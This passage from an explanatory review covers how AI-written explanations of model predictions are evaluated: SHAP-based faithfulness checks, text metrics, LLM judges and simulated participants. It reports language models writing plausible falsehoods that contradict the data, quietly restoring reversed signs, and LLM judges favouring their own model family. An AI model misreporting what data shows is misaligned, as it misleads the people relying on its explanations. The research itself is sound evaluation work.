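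*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* later checked a different extraction model by hand. It used a Grok model, from a company that had supplied none of the models that wrote the narratives. Of the 100 forms inspected, 94 were fully correct and the other six had one error each. Each form has around ten entries, so the error rate was about 0.6 per hundred entries.

A crude extractor can make the measured sign agreement badly wrong. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) ran two extractors on the same narratives about patients' risk of diabetes and stroke. One was a language model, and the other used fixed rules, such as looking for "raises" or "positive contribution" near a feature's name. For the paper's reimplementation of Explingo, the narrative-writing system by Zytek and colleagues, sign agreement was 0.075 under the rules and 0.999 under the language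 model. These narratives were very short and stated directions in free wording that the rules could not recognise. Anyone comparing sign agreement across papers should first check that the papers used similar extractors.

Once an extractor works, a program can check every narrative before a customer sees it, or return the errors to the narrative writer for correction. It can also find errors that readers would probably miss. In the experiment with reversed signs, the models restored the original sign far more often than the roughly 4% expected from their error rate on normal tables. In the student data, they did this most often for the number of classes a student had failed before, where a faithful report of the reversed table would have been hard to make sense of. The restored versions read better than faithful ones would have, so readers in a preference study might have favored them.

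### Faithfulness figures from 2026

With normal tables, the four models of 2024 got between 96% and nearly 100% of signs right. The 2026 fairness study found a much wider spread. In that study, five models wrote narratives for 400 people who had received an unfavourable decision about credit, promotion, schooling or law school admission. Each prompt identified the three most important features.

| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
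|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

With three features per narrative, GPT-4o-mini's sign accuracy amounts to nearly one wrong direction per narrative, compared with about one in every 24 narratives for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two smallest models did worst, so choosing a cheap model to write explanations means more wrong directions, which fluent prose can hide.

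In 86% of the sign errors, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* calls statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP table "plausible falsehoods". In the data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, yet GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women in the sample were about twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, against 70% of men. No individual reader could have noticed this difference, because it appears only when someone checks many narratives against their tables.

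Musicco and colleagues report sign agreement close to 1 for most of the 14 system variants they tested with mid-sized Qwen and Gemma models. The medical data may have been easier, since a language model would predict anyway that high blood sugar raises the risk of diabetes.

Their own system scored much lower when it wrote for patients, with 0 for values, 0.698 for signs and 0.789 for ranks. The value and rank scores partly reflect deliberate choices. The system withheld raw numbers from patients and moved features they could change, such as body mass index, up the order by an average of 0.62 places. A low rank score can therefore mean that the writer adapted the text to its reader. The sign score is more worrying because neither choice explains it, and a single prompt asking the same models to write for patients scored 0.99. The patient texts either got some directions wrong or left them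 too vague to extract.

### Measures that do not use the table

The assumptions in a narrative have no row in the SHAP table to match. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to measure how reasonable they are with *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model finds a text more surprising:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the next token (a word or part of a word), and N is the number of tokens. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. For one small Llama model, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

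When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions from real narratives by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it did not rise consistently when models wrote from the reversed tables, and for two of the four models it fell. This is probably because the models found sensible-sounding ways to justify the reversed claims. Perplexity also depends on spelling and on how common a phrase is, so a true but unusual assumption may have higher perplexity than a familiar myth.

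Another approach compares a narrative with one that a person wrote about the same prediction. An *embedding* model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that for 42 of 60 human narratives, the closest match among 60 narratives by GPT-4o was the one about the same prediction. With BLEURT, an older measure trained to imitate human ratings, the number was 29. But embeddings are poor at detecting errors. Reversing the order and signs in the table lowered the average similarity by at most 0.011, from about 0.92 or 0.93, because the narratives still discussed the same features.

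Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "The two goals raised the team's chances", the false sentence "The two goals lowered the team's chances" shares six of its seven words. "Scoring twice made the award more likely" is a fair paraphrase but shares only "the".

These metrics also agree poorly with human ratings. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie's *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (2021) collected ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. It found that embedding-based metrics tracked the ratings better than word overlap did. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) describes BLEURT as having a distinct advantage over BLEU in that study.

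*e-ViL* (2021), a larger comparison from the same year, was less encouraging. It covers 3,566 generated explanations of answers to questions about images. Up to three people rated whether each explanation justified the answer. The best of ten metrics, the embedding-based BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.293 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. BLEURT reached 0.248, little better than some word-overlap metrics. On the dataset with the most complex and speculative explanations, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings. Such explanations can be phrased in more ways, so a good one is less likely to resemble the reference. *e-ViL* still used automatic metrics to choose its models' settings, because human ratings would have cost too much.

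Reference-based metrics are still used and may carry some information. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* that word overlap penalises varied wording, but they also report that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore correlated strongly with how much the explanations helped other models classify texts. The more basic problem for narratives about predictions is that reference texts rarely exist, as Cedro and Martens point out.

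Cedro and Martens instead measure whether a text reads as a narrative at all, using seven metrics they proposed in 2026. The *Continuous Structure Rate* is the proportional rise in perplexity when a program shuffles the sentences, since order should matter more in a story than in a list. The *Fluency-Diversity Rate* is D²/ln(perplexity), where D is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. The other five start from r, a number that is lower when the text becomes predictable faster as sentences accumulate. Each divides r by the square of some other quantity, such as the share of words that are verbs. For the narrative and the plain description of the same credit decision, the results were:

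| Metric | Better if | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Structure Rate | higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fluency-Diversity Rate | higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| r adjusted for distinct two-word sequences | lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| r adjusted for connectives | lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| r adjusted for cause-and-effect phrases | lower | 222.57 | undefined (it has none) |
| r adjusted for distinct words | lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
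| r adjusted for verbs | lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

Cedro and Martens justify the new metrics with a nonsense text that scores well on standard ones. It includes the statement "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". But at least one of the new metrics has the same weakness. The nonsense text has a D of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37, so its Fluency-Diversity Rate is 0.94²/ln(17.37) = 0.31, the same as the real narrative's.

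None of the seven metrics uses the SHAP table, so a text can score well even when it is wrong. In one credit example from Cedro and Martens, the applicant's large loan counts against them and their young age counts in their favour, according to SHAP. The narrative by XAIstories, the method of Martens and colleagues, presents the loan as a possible sign of ability to repay and the age as a concern. XAIstories was one of the two methods with the best average ranks on these metrics. Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they have not tested the metrics against large-scale human assessment. The metrics can distinguish templates from flowing prose, but we do not yet know whether higher-scoring texts help readers more.

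### When the table misdescribes the model

A narrative can match the SHAP table perfectly on rank, sign and value and still mislead readers about the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume that the table is correct, though they cite critics of SHAP who dispute this. To test the table itself, researchers have to check it against the model.

*Feature-removal tests* do this by withholding features. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the basic version, *erasure*: remove the features that the explanation ranks highest, and the decision should change; remove the lowest-ranked ones, and it should not. Two measures put numbers on this:

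comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top features)

A good explanation of a model's positive prediction has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on the features the explanation identifies, and sufficiency near zero, because those features were enough by themselves to produce it.

The two-feature model by Létoffé and colleagues shows what such a test can catch. In that model, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet SHAP credits only feature 2. Averaging over the possible values of whichever feature is missing gives:

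| Feature removed | Its SHAP value | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 | +0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

Feature 2 is supposedly important, but removing it doesn't change the output, so its comprehensiveness is zero. The output does change, by 0.25, when the supposedly irrelevant feature is removed. A narrative that attributed the prediction entirely to feature 2 would match the table perfectly, but this test would show that it is wrong.

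However, removal tests measure a feature's effect when it is revealed last, whereas SHAP averages its effect over every order, so a defender of SHAP could fairly reply that the two measure different things. Removal tests also work poorly when features duplicate each other. If the forest could reach the same prediction from either goals or shots on target, removing one of them would change nothing, although the forest uses both. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse.

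An evaluator who removes a feature must also choose a value to replace it, because a random forest usually needs a number for every feature. Replacing the shots with zero but leaving the two goals describes a team that could hardly exist. No such team appeared in the training data, so the forest's output may reflect how strange the input is more than how important shots are.

Other tests check for consistency. If two models always make the same predictions, an explanation method should explain them the same way. If a small change to an input does not change the prediction, the explanation should not change much. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use such tests to find counterexamples, which exist for every method. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular task or range of inputs, which would be more useful to a bank with only one model to explain.

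### When there is no table

When a language model explains its own answer, evaluators can test the explanation by editing the input. Suppose a chatbot predicts that Brazil will win the award because it scored twice. If the chatbot gives the same answer once the evaluator removes the goals from the input, they were probably not the reason, or not the only one. The evaluator can also keep the goals and change something the explanation left out, for example by replacing Brazil with Panama. If the answer changes, the explanation omitted a cause.

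Herrewijnen and colleagues distrust these tests partly because a chatbot's answers vary. Asking each version many times reduces this problem. If the chatbot says yes 18 times out of 20 for Brazil and 6 times out of 20 for Panama, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Repetition does not help when evidence is duplicated or when the chatbot answers from memory.

Evaluators can also let the model choose the edit, as *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* does. The study found that rationales made the edits look more human but work less well. People judging by appearance could therefore have preferred the less accurate edits, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning.

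Input edits can also show what influences a model that writes narratives about another model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* changed one personal attribute in the prompt and nothing else. Relabelling students in good health as being in bad health raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. Nearly half of its mentions of poor health presented it as affecting the prediction. The forest that made the predictions had never received any health data, and the prompt included this fact. These claims were therefore false, and the edit shows that the health label produced them.

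AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search, leave a log that can serve in place of a table. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) break the user's goal into small requirements and use a language model to find where the agent treated each one as settled. Fixed rules then check whether the log contains evidence for it. For example, if an agent books a flight as the cheapest available without comparing prices, the rules would report a mismatch. The log records what the agent did and what information it had, but not the computation inside the language model, so an explanation can match the log and still give the wrong reason for a choice.

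## The case for language models as judges

No formula can measure whether a fan would follow a narrative or find its assumptions sensible, although a program can confirm that the narrative gives the right sign for the football team's shots. People can judge such qualities, but asking them about every draft costs too much. Supporters of LLM judges argue that a language model can do this instead. It receives the explanation, the data behind it and written criteria, and returns a grade for less than a cent. Researchers can rerun the same prompt whenever they change the explanations.

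### One grading call from prompt to score

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues publish a complete prompt from XAI-ARENA, their system for grading explanations with GPT-5.4. It concerns a telephone company's customer, whom a model expects to stay with a probability of 0.904. The explanation comes from DiCE, a method that looks for changes to the input that would reverse a prediction. The prompt has five parts:

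1. A role. The judge should answer as an end user with no technical background who wants a clear, simple explanation.
2. The context. This covers the task, the dataset, the type of model, the prediction and five of the customer's details.
3. The explanation. DiCE found three sets of changes. In the first, the customer adds online backup and paperless billing, and their total charges rise from 221.35 to 8,284.91.
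4. The criteria. There are eight questions, such as "How clearly is the explanation presented?", and a scale from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent).
5. The reply format. The judge must return eight whole numbers and justify each in at most 15 words.

A program then reads the scores from the reply (for example, 4, 5, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 4) and stores them with the role, the explanation method and the model type. The researchers compare averages over many replies.

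This example also shows why a judge might be useful. The first set of changes gives the customer online backup but leaves their device protection listed as "No internet service", so it describes a customer who could not exist. A program that only tested whether the changes reversed the prediction would accept it. Anyone who knows that online backup needs the internet could notice the contradiction, and a language model has enough general knowledge to detect it too.

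The reply format puts all eight scores before the justifications, and a language model writes its reply in order. Unless the model reasons before replying, the justifications cannot have influenced the scores, so they are self-explanations with the usual weaknesses.

### Design choices that change the score

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the design of judges built on ten recent models. The judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, all of which people had also rated. The judges also marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, given the correct answers for reference. None of these tasks involved explanations, but a team building a judge for narratives has to make the same design choices.

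| Choice | Options | Largest or clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, 0 to 100 | Changing only the scale moved average toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale |
| Prompt | Minimal, short with examples, or long with rules, steps and examples | With the long prompt, 52.4% of marking errors were wrong answers accepted as right, against 81.3% with the minimal one |
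| Reasoning effort | Low or medium | No meaningful effect on marking |
| Model | Ten models | Where judges nearly all agreed, the share of errors that were too lenient ranged from 0% to 100% |

Averaged over all the sentences, a typical judge's ratings differed from people's by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in that average, so the typical error for a single sentence was larger, at 0.49 points. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to compare two prompts over hundreds of narratives but too imprecise to decide whether a bank should show a customer one narrative.

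The scale from −3 to 3 caused the most trouble. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" and gave it to harmless sentences that should have scored −3. The same could happen with a criterion such as "contains errors", which has no neutral midpoint. Finer scales also reduced error slightly, with a typical error per sentence of 0.44 points on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, compared with 0.55 on the other two.

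The prompt's length hardly affected how many answers the judges marked correctly, but it changed the kind of mistake they made. This matters if a judge decides which narratives customers see, because two equally accurate judges can make opposite mistakes, one letting false narratives through and the other rejecting good ones. The judges' average accuracy of 96.5% is hard to interpret because, for 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct mark from a vote in which at least 90% of the judge designs agreed. Most judges were bound to do well on those answers.

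Depending on the design, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from people's ratings by 35% to 37%, which seems worth the extra calls when the quality being judged is subjective.

Reasoning before scoring helps some judges more than others. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of chatbot answers with known human preferences. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.2 points. Adding a rubric with five criteria changed each judge's agreement by at most 2.2 points. Combining the rubric, the reasoning and a second call with the answers in reverse order worked best for three of the five judges. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest agreement of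 any judge, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no loss from reducing the reasoning effort, but all ten of their models were reasoning models, which probably reason enough even on a low setting.

Design mattered more for toxicity than for sentiment, and people agreed less with one another about toxicity. Explanation quality is also subjective, so judging narratives is probably more like judging toxicity.

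### Explingo's grader

Explingo, which Zytek and colleagues introduced in December 2024, has one component that writes narratives from SHAP values and another that grades them. Both use GPT-4o. The grader has four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the values and directions in the narrative are correct | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | Whether the narrative includes every feature, value and direction | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
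| Fluency | How well the style matches up to five hand-written examples | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | How short the narrative is for the number of features | 0 to 4 | 1 |

GPT-4o grades the first three criteria five times each, and the system takes the average. A formula handles conciseness. If L is the number of words, F the number of features and M the longest acceptable number of words per feature, then

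conciseness = 4 × (2 − L / (F × M))

with a maximum of 4 and a minimum of 0. The weights give every criterion a maximum of 4 points, so the highest total is 16.

If M is 15, a football narrative that covers four features in 75 words scores 4 × (2 − 75/60) = 3 for conciseness. If it is accurate, leaves out one value and scores 3 for fluency, its total is 4 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12. Another narrative that wrongly says the low number of shots helped the team, but is complete, fluent and short, scores 0 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is also 12. Users can give accuracy more weight, but a separate minimum for accuracy would be safer, because good style should not make up for a false statement.

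The advantage of a language-model judge is clearest in grading fluency. One organisation may want "increased the output by $10,203" and another "about $10,200 more", and no formula in Explingo could detect each house style. Zytek and colleagues tested the fluency grades on hand-written narratives in nine styles. Narratives scored higher when the judge compared them with examples in their own style than with examples in another. The gap widened with more examples, but grew little after five.

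For accuracy and completeness, they compared GPT-4o's grades with human labels on 50 narratives each. For accuracy, they first asked GPT-4o only how accurate the information was. It gave failing grades to correct narratives that left out some values, and often missed a wrong direction when the number beside it was right. The researchers added instructions about both problems and asked for reasoning before the grade. For completeness, they told GPT-4o to go through the features one by one. They kept revising until it agreed with at least 95% of the labels, and the final agreement was 96% (48 out of 50) for both criteria.

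These figures are probably too high, because Zytek and colleagues adjusted each prompt on the same 50 narratives they used to measure it. Some changes may have fixed mistakes that occur only in those narratives. A fair test would have used 50 new narratives, and even then agreement on 48 would have been compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%. Still, Zytek and colleagues checked their judge against people, which is uncommon. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a review in which fewer than 8% of text-generation studies with an LLM judge had done so.

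The grader then did badly on some of the narratives it was built to assess. With the two best ways of prompting the writer, the average accuracy score was 1.76 out of 4 on one set of mushroom narratives and exactly 0 on one set about malware in PDF files. One mushroom narrative said that broad gills and a lack of odour made the mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Both features had positive SHAP values, so the statement was correct, but the grader gave it 0. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about poison. It may also have compared the statement with general information about mushrooms instead of with the table.

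The PDF narratives used phrases such as "the larger file size", following the style of the hand-written examples. The grader had no information about typical file sizes, so it could not check the comparison and apparently marked it as wrong. Giving the grader the average values might have solved this.

Zytek and colleagues suggest using the grader as a safeguard that replaces poor narratives with a chart. If that safeguard had required a minimum accuracy score, it would have rejected every narrative in the PDF set. Repeating each grade five times would not have helped, because the grader was consistent even when it was wrong. The researchers had set up an alert to go off if fewer than four of the five grades agreed, and it never did.

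Lukassen and colleagues cite 2024 research in which LLM judges reproduced human conclusions about broad qualities but were weaker at verifying numbers. This suggests using the extraction method of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues to check signs and values, and an LLM judge to grade style.

### XAI-ARENA's grades and their human test

XAI-ARENA applies a judge on a much larger scale. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used it to compare SHAP, DiCE and three other explanation methods:

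- LIME gives feature contributions, as SHAP does, but finds them by fitting a simple model to similar cases.
- Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when a program shuffles one feature.
- Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with a feature.

The judge made 17,252 evaluations of the explanations, taking the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. It graded simplicity, clarity, adequacy for the task, actionability, transparency, faithfulness, overall interpretability and whether the explanation helped the user trust the model the right amount. SHAP had the highest grades for transparency and faithfulness, DiCE for clarity and actionability, and permutation importance for simplicity and interpretability. The role made the most difference to the simplicity grades, which were 1.84 points lower when the judge acted as an end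 user than when it acted as a developer.

The researchers tested the judge by comparing its average grades with those of 48 human participants, for four text explanations graded on eight qualities. Across the 32 pairs of explanation and quality, the rank correlation was 0.693, where 1 would mean that the judge and the participants put the pairs in the same order. This figure combines differences between qualities with differences between explanations. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, where the judge's ranking was almost the reverse of the participants'. None of these separate figures is reliable, because each is based on only four explanations.

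The human test also did not check each role separately. The researchers averaged the judge's grades over all four roles and compared them with the average participant's. We therefore don't know whether the model's "manager" grades resemble those of real managers, which is the comparison a company would care about.

The choice of judge made a large difference for some qualities. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 repeat 9,988 of the evaluations. For interpretability, or how understandable an explanation was, the rank correlation was 0.673 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.183 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral, and −0.015 (essentially no correlation) between Claude and Mistral. A team that had used Mistral could have reached different conclusions from the same explanations.

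### What a grade for faithfulness measures

XAI-ARENA has the judge grade how closely an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared these faithfulness grades with results from a feature-removal test and with stability, meaning whether a method gives similar explanations for slightly altered inputs. The grades had a rank correlation of −0.127 with the feature-removal results, so explanations that did better on the test got slightly lower grades, if anything. The correlation between the grades and the stability of the feature ranking was 0.749.

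A stable explanation need not be faithful. A method that attributed every prediction to shirt colour would be perfectly stable, even if the model ignored shirt colour. The judge also could not have observed stability, because each prompt contained only one explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that the correlation between stability and rated faithfulness may partly reflect a difference between the two methods, because SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and was also generally rated as more faithful.

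The judge may have relied on the methods' reputations. The prompt names the explanation method and the type of model but doesn't include the model itself or any experiment on it. The judge therefore lacks the information to assess faithfulness to the model and has to use what it learned about SHAP and LIME in training. The grades fit this account. The method alone accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness grades, and SHAP scored 2.23 points higher than LIME. Explanations of logistic regression, which has a reputation for being easy to interpret, scored 0.81 points higher than explanations of neural networks. Real differences between the methods could also produce some of this pattern. Researchers could test for the effect of reputation by giving the judge the same numbers with the labels "SHAP" and "LIME" swapped.

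Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about people also applies here, because a language model that has no access to the explained model can judge only plausibility. Explingo's accuracy question is easier to answer because the prompt includes the SHAP values, so the judge can compare the narrative with the table, although it can make mistakes. If researchers also gave the judge the results of experiments on the explained model, it would have some evidence about whether the table describes that model.

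### Training a judge on human ratings

A team can also train a model to reproduce people's ratings. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 scenarios, each with an explanation of what would have to change for a different outcome. Some explanations were deliberately poor, such as those that told people to change their age or lower their level of education. The researchers had 206 people rate the explanations on eight qualities, including feasibility, fairness and trust, and kept the answers of 196. They averaged the ratings for each scenario and quality, then sorted the 240 averages into low, medium and high.

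They then fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on 80% of the items and tested them on the rest, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Test | Best model without fine-tuning | Best model with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of scenario and quality | 63% | 85% |
| New scenarios | 59% | 81% |

The second row is better evidence. In the first test, a model might have seen a scenario's satisfaction rating in training and then had to predict its completeness rating. People's ratings of most qualities rose and fell together, so one rating was a strong clue to another. A team grading new explanations will not have such clues.

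Even the 81% comes from only six new scenarios, and accuracy varied widely between the qualities being rated. For trust, meaning whether people believed the suggested changes would work, the best model was right half the time both before and after fine-tuning. For understandability it was always right. But the researchers had written every explanation to be understandable, and the average ratings all lay between 3.92 and 5.58 out of 6, so a model could have done well by learning to answer "high" nearly every time.

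An average can also hide disagreement between readers. When Domnich and colleagues trained models on the answers of four individual participants, accuracy was 87% to 90% for three of them but 66% for the fourth. The judge may suit some readers better than others, although four people are too few to estimate how many.

Experts may be harder to imitate than the general public. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had language models judge whether passages from European human rights cases were good enough to explain a predicted outcome. The models' agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair, and this estimate was unreliable because it came from just 30 documents. The models also often disagreed about the same document, while the expert's judgements were stable.

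### Position, length and own-family bias

LLM judges can respond to features of a text that are unrelated to its quality. Researchers have mostly measured these biases on chatbot answers, so the exact figures may not apply to explanations. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that the biases also occur with images, so showing the judge a SHAP plot would not avoid them.

A judge has position bias if it favours one of two texts because it comes first or second. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare pairs of answers in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases overall, and in 78.8% for Gemma. Random indecision cannot explain these rates, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is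 at most 50%. Gemma's rate is what we would expect if it picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, most of them newer. But the test used pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict, so it could miss a judge whose verdict depends on the order when two different answers are close in quality.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This cancels the bias but discards information. With Gemma, nearly four fifths of the comparisons would become ties. On pairs in which one answer was clearly better, Soumik found that this remedy reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because it turned correct verdicts into ties. A true narrative and one with a reversed sign would form such a pair. Explingo and XAI-ARENA avoid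 the problem by grading one explanation at a time, but their results then depend more on the scale and on how lenient the judge is.

To measure length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Length bias |
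|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The direction of the bias varies between judges, so a correction that works for one could make another worse. None of the prompting strategies that Soumik tried reduced the bias for every model. A team can measure its own judge's bias with similar pairs, or score length with a formula instead of having the judge grade it, as Explingo does. But the judge's other grades may still depend on length, and a simple penalty for long texts would unfairly lower the scores of narratives that need the space. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, the judges correctly preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases.

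Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A judge comparing a bulleted list of SHAP values with a narrative might choose the list for its bullets. Removing the formatting first would prevent this, but wouldn't suit a team that wants to test layout as well.

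Own-family bias is a judge's preference for text from its own model or others in the same family. It is hard to measure because those models may write better answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after the researchers accounted for human preferences.

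Familiarity may partly explain the judges' bias toward their own model family. The judges assigned each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other families' answers, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the statistical effect. If familiarity is part of the cause, hiding the name of the model that wrote a text should make little difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, found that revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias.

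The bias also exists in more recent models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots respond to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. The judges were modestly less likely to mark a response from their own family as unacceptable, even after a statistical adjustment for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. The same adjustment can estimate quality without the family effect, but only if several judges have graded responses from several models.

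Explingo is exposed to this bias because GPT-4o both writes and grades its narratives. Some of the examples that guide the writing also had to receive near-perfect scores from GPT-4o, so higher scores may partly mean that the narratives have moved closer to GPT-4o's preferences. Domnich and colleagues warn of this kind of "gaming" when developers optimise explanations against a model's grades.

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the narratives, or a panel in which no family dominates. When Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, the result changed in 18.5% of comparisons. But an unrelated judge may apply a different standard. A team comparing narratives by GPT and Claude could choose Mistral as a neutral judge, but in XAI-ARENA Mistral's interpretability grades had almost nothing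 in common with Claude's. The team would still need human ratings to find out which judge agreed more with its readers.

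## The case for language models as simulated participants

An LLM judge gives an opinion of a narrative. Supporters of simulated participants think the language model should do the reader's task instead. After reading why the forest gave one football team a 55% chance of the award, the language model predicts what the forest will output for another team. The researcher compares this prediction with the forest's actual output. The narrative's score is the improvement it brings:

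gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If a language model predicts 62 of 100 outputs correctly without narratives and 70 with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. Its predictions are scored against the forest's actual outputs, so fluency alone doesn't raise the score, and a misleading narrative should lower it. Unlike the judge in XAI-ARENA, a simulated participant doesn't need evidence about how the explained model works, because it isn't asked to judge whether the explanation is faithful. The main uncertainty is whether explanations that help a language model also help people.

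### From trained agents to language models

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tried the idea with small machine-learning models. Their system, SimEvals, trains an agent on the information that a study participant would see, such as the features of a case and its SHAP values, until it can answer the study's questions. It trains a separate agent for each explanation method and compares their accuracy on new cases. In one of three tasks, the question was whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. The researchers put the same question to 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each row of this table:

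| Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM (a model that adds up one curve per feature) | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

Agents and people both did far better with LIME than with anything else. Both also did best with LIME at predicting a model's output, and much better with SHAP and GAM than with other explanations at detecting faulty training data. But the agent's accuracy did not predict people's accuracy well. The agent was almost perfect with LIME, while only some people learned how to use the scores. Small differences in the agent's accuracy were also unreliable guides to people's results, since SHAP slightly helped the agent but people with SHAP did no better than people without an explanation. An agent can show whether an explanation contains the information a task requires, but not whether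 a person can find it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the test.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations in prose. They asked whether someone who reads a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related questions, a property they call *counterfactual simulatability*. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Two measures describe such explanations:

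precision = correct expectations / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If an explanation implies answers to eight related questions and the model gives the expected answer to six, the explanation's precision is 75%. An explanation that says humans eat no meat is more general than one that says Muslims eat no pork, because it applies to more questions. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, so they led readers to expect the wrong answer from the model on about one in six related questions.

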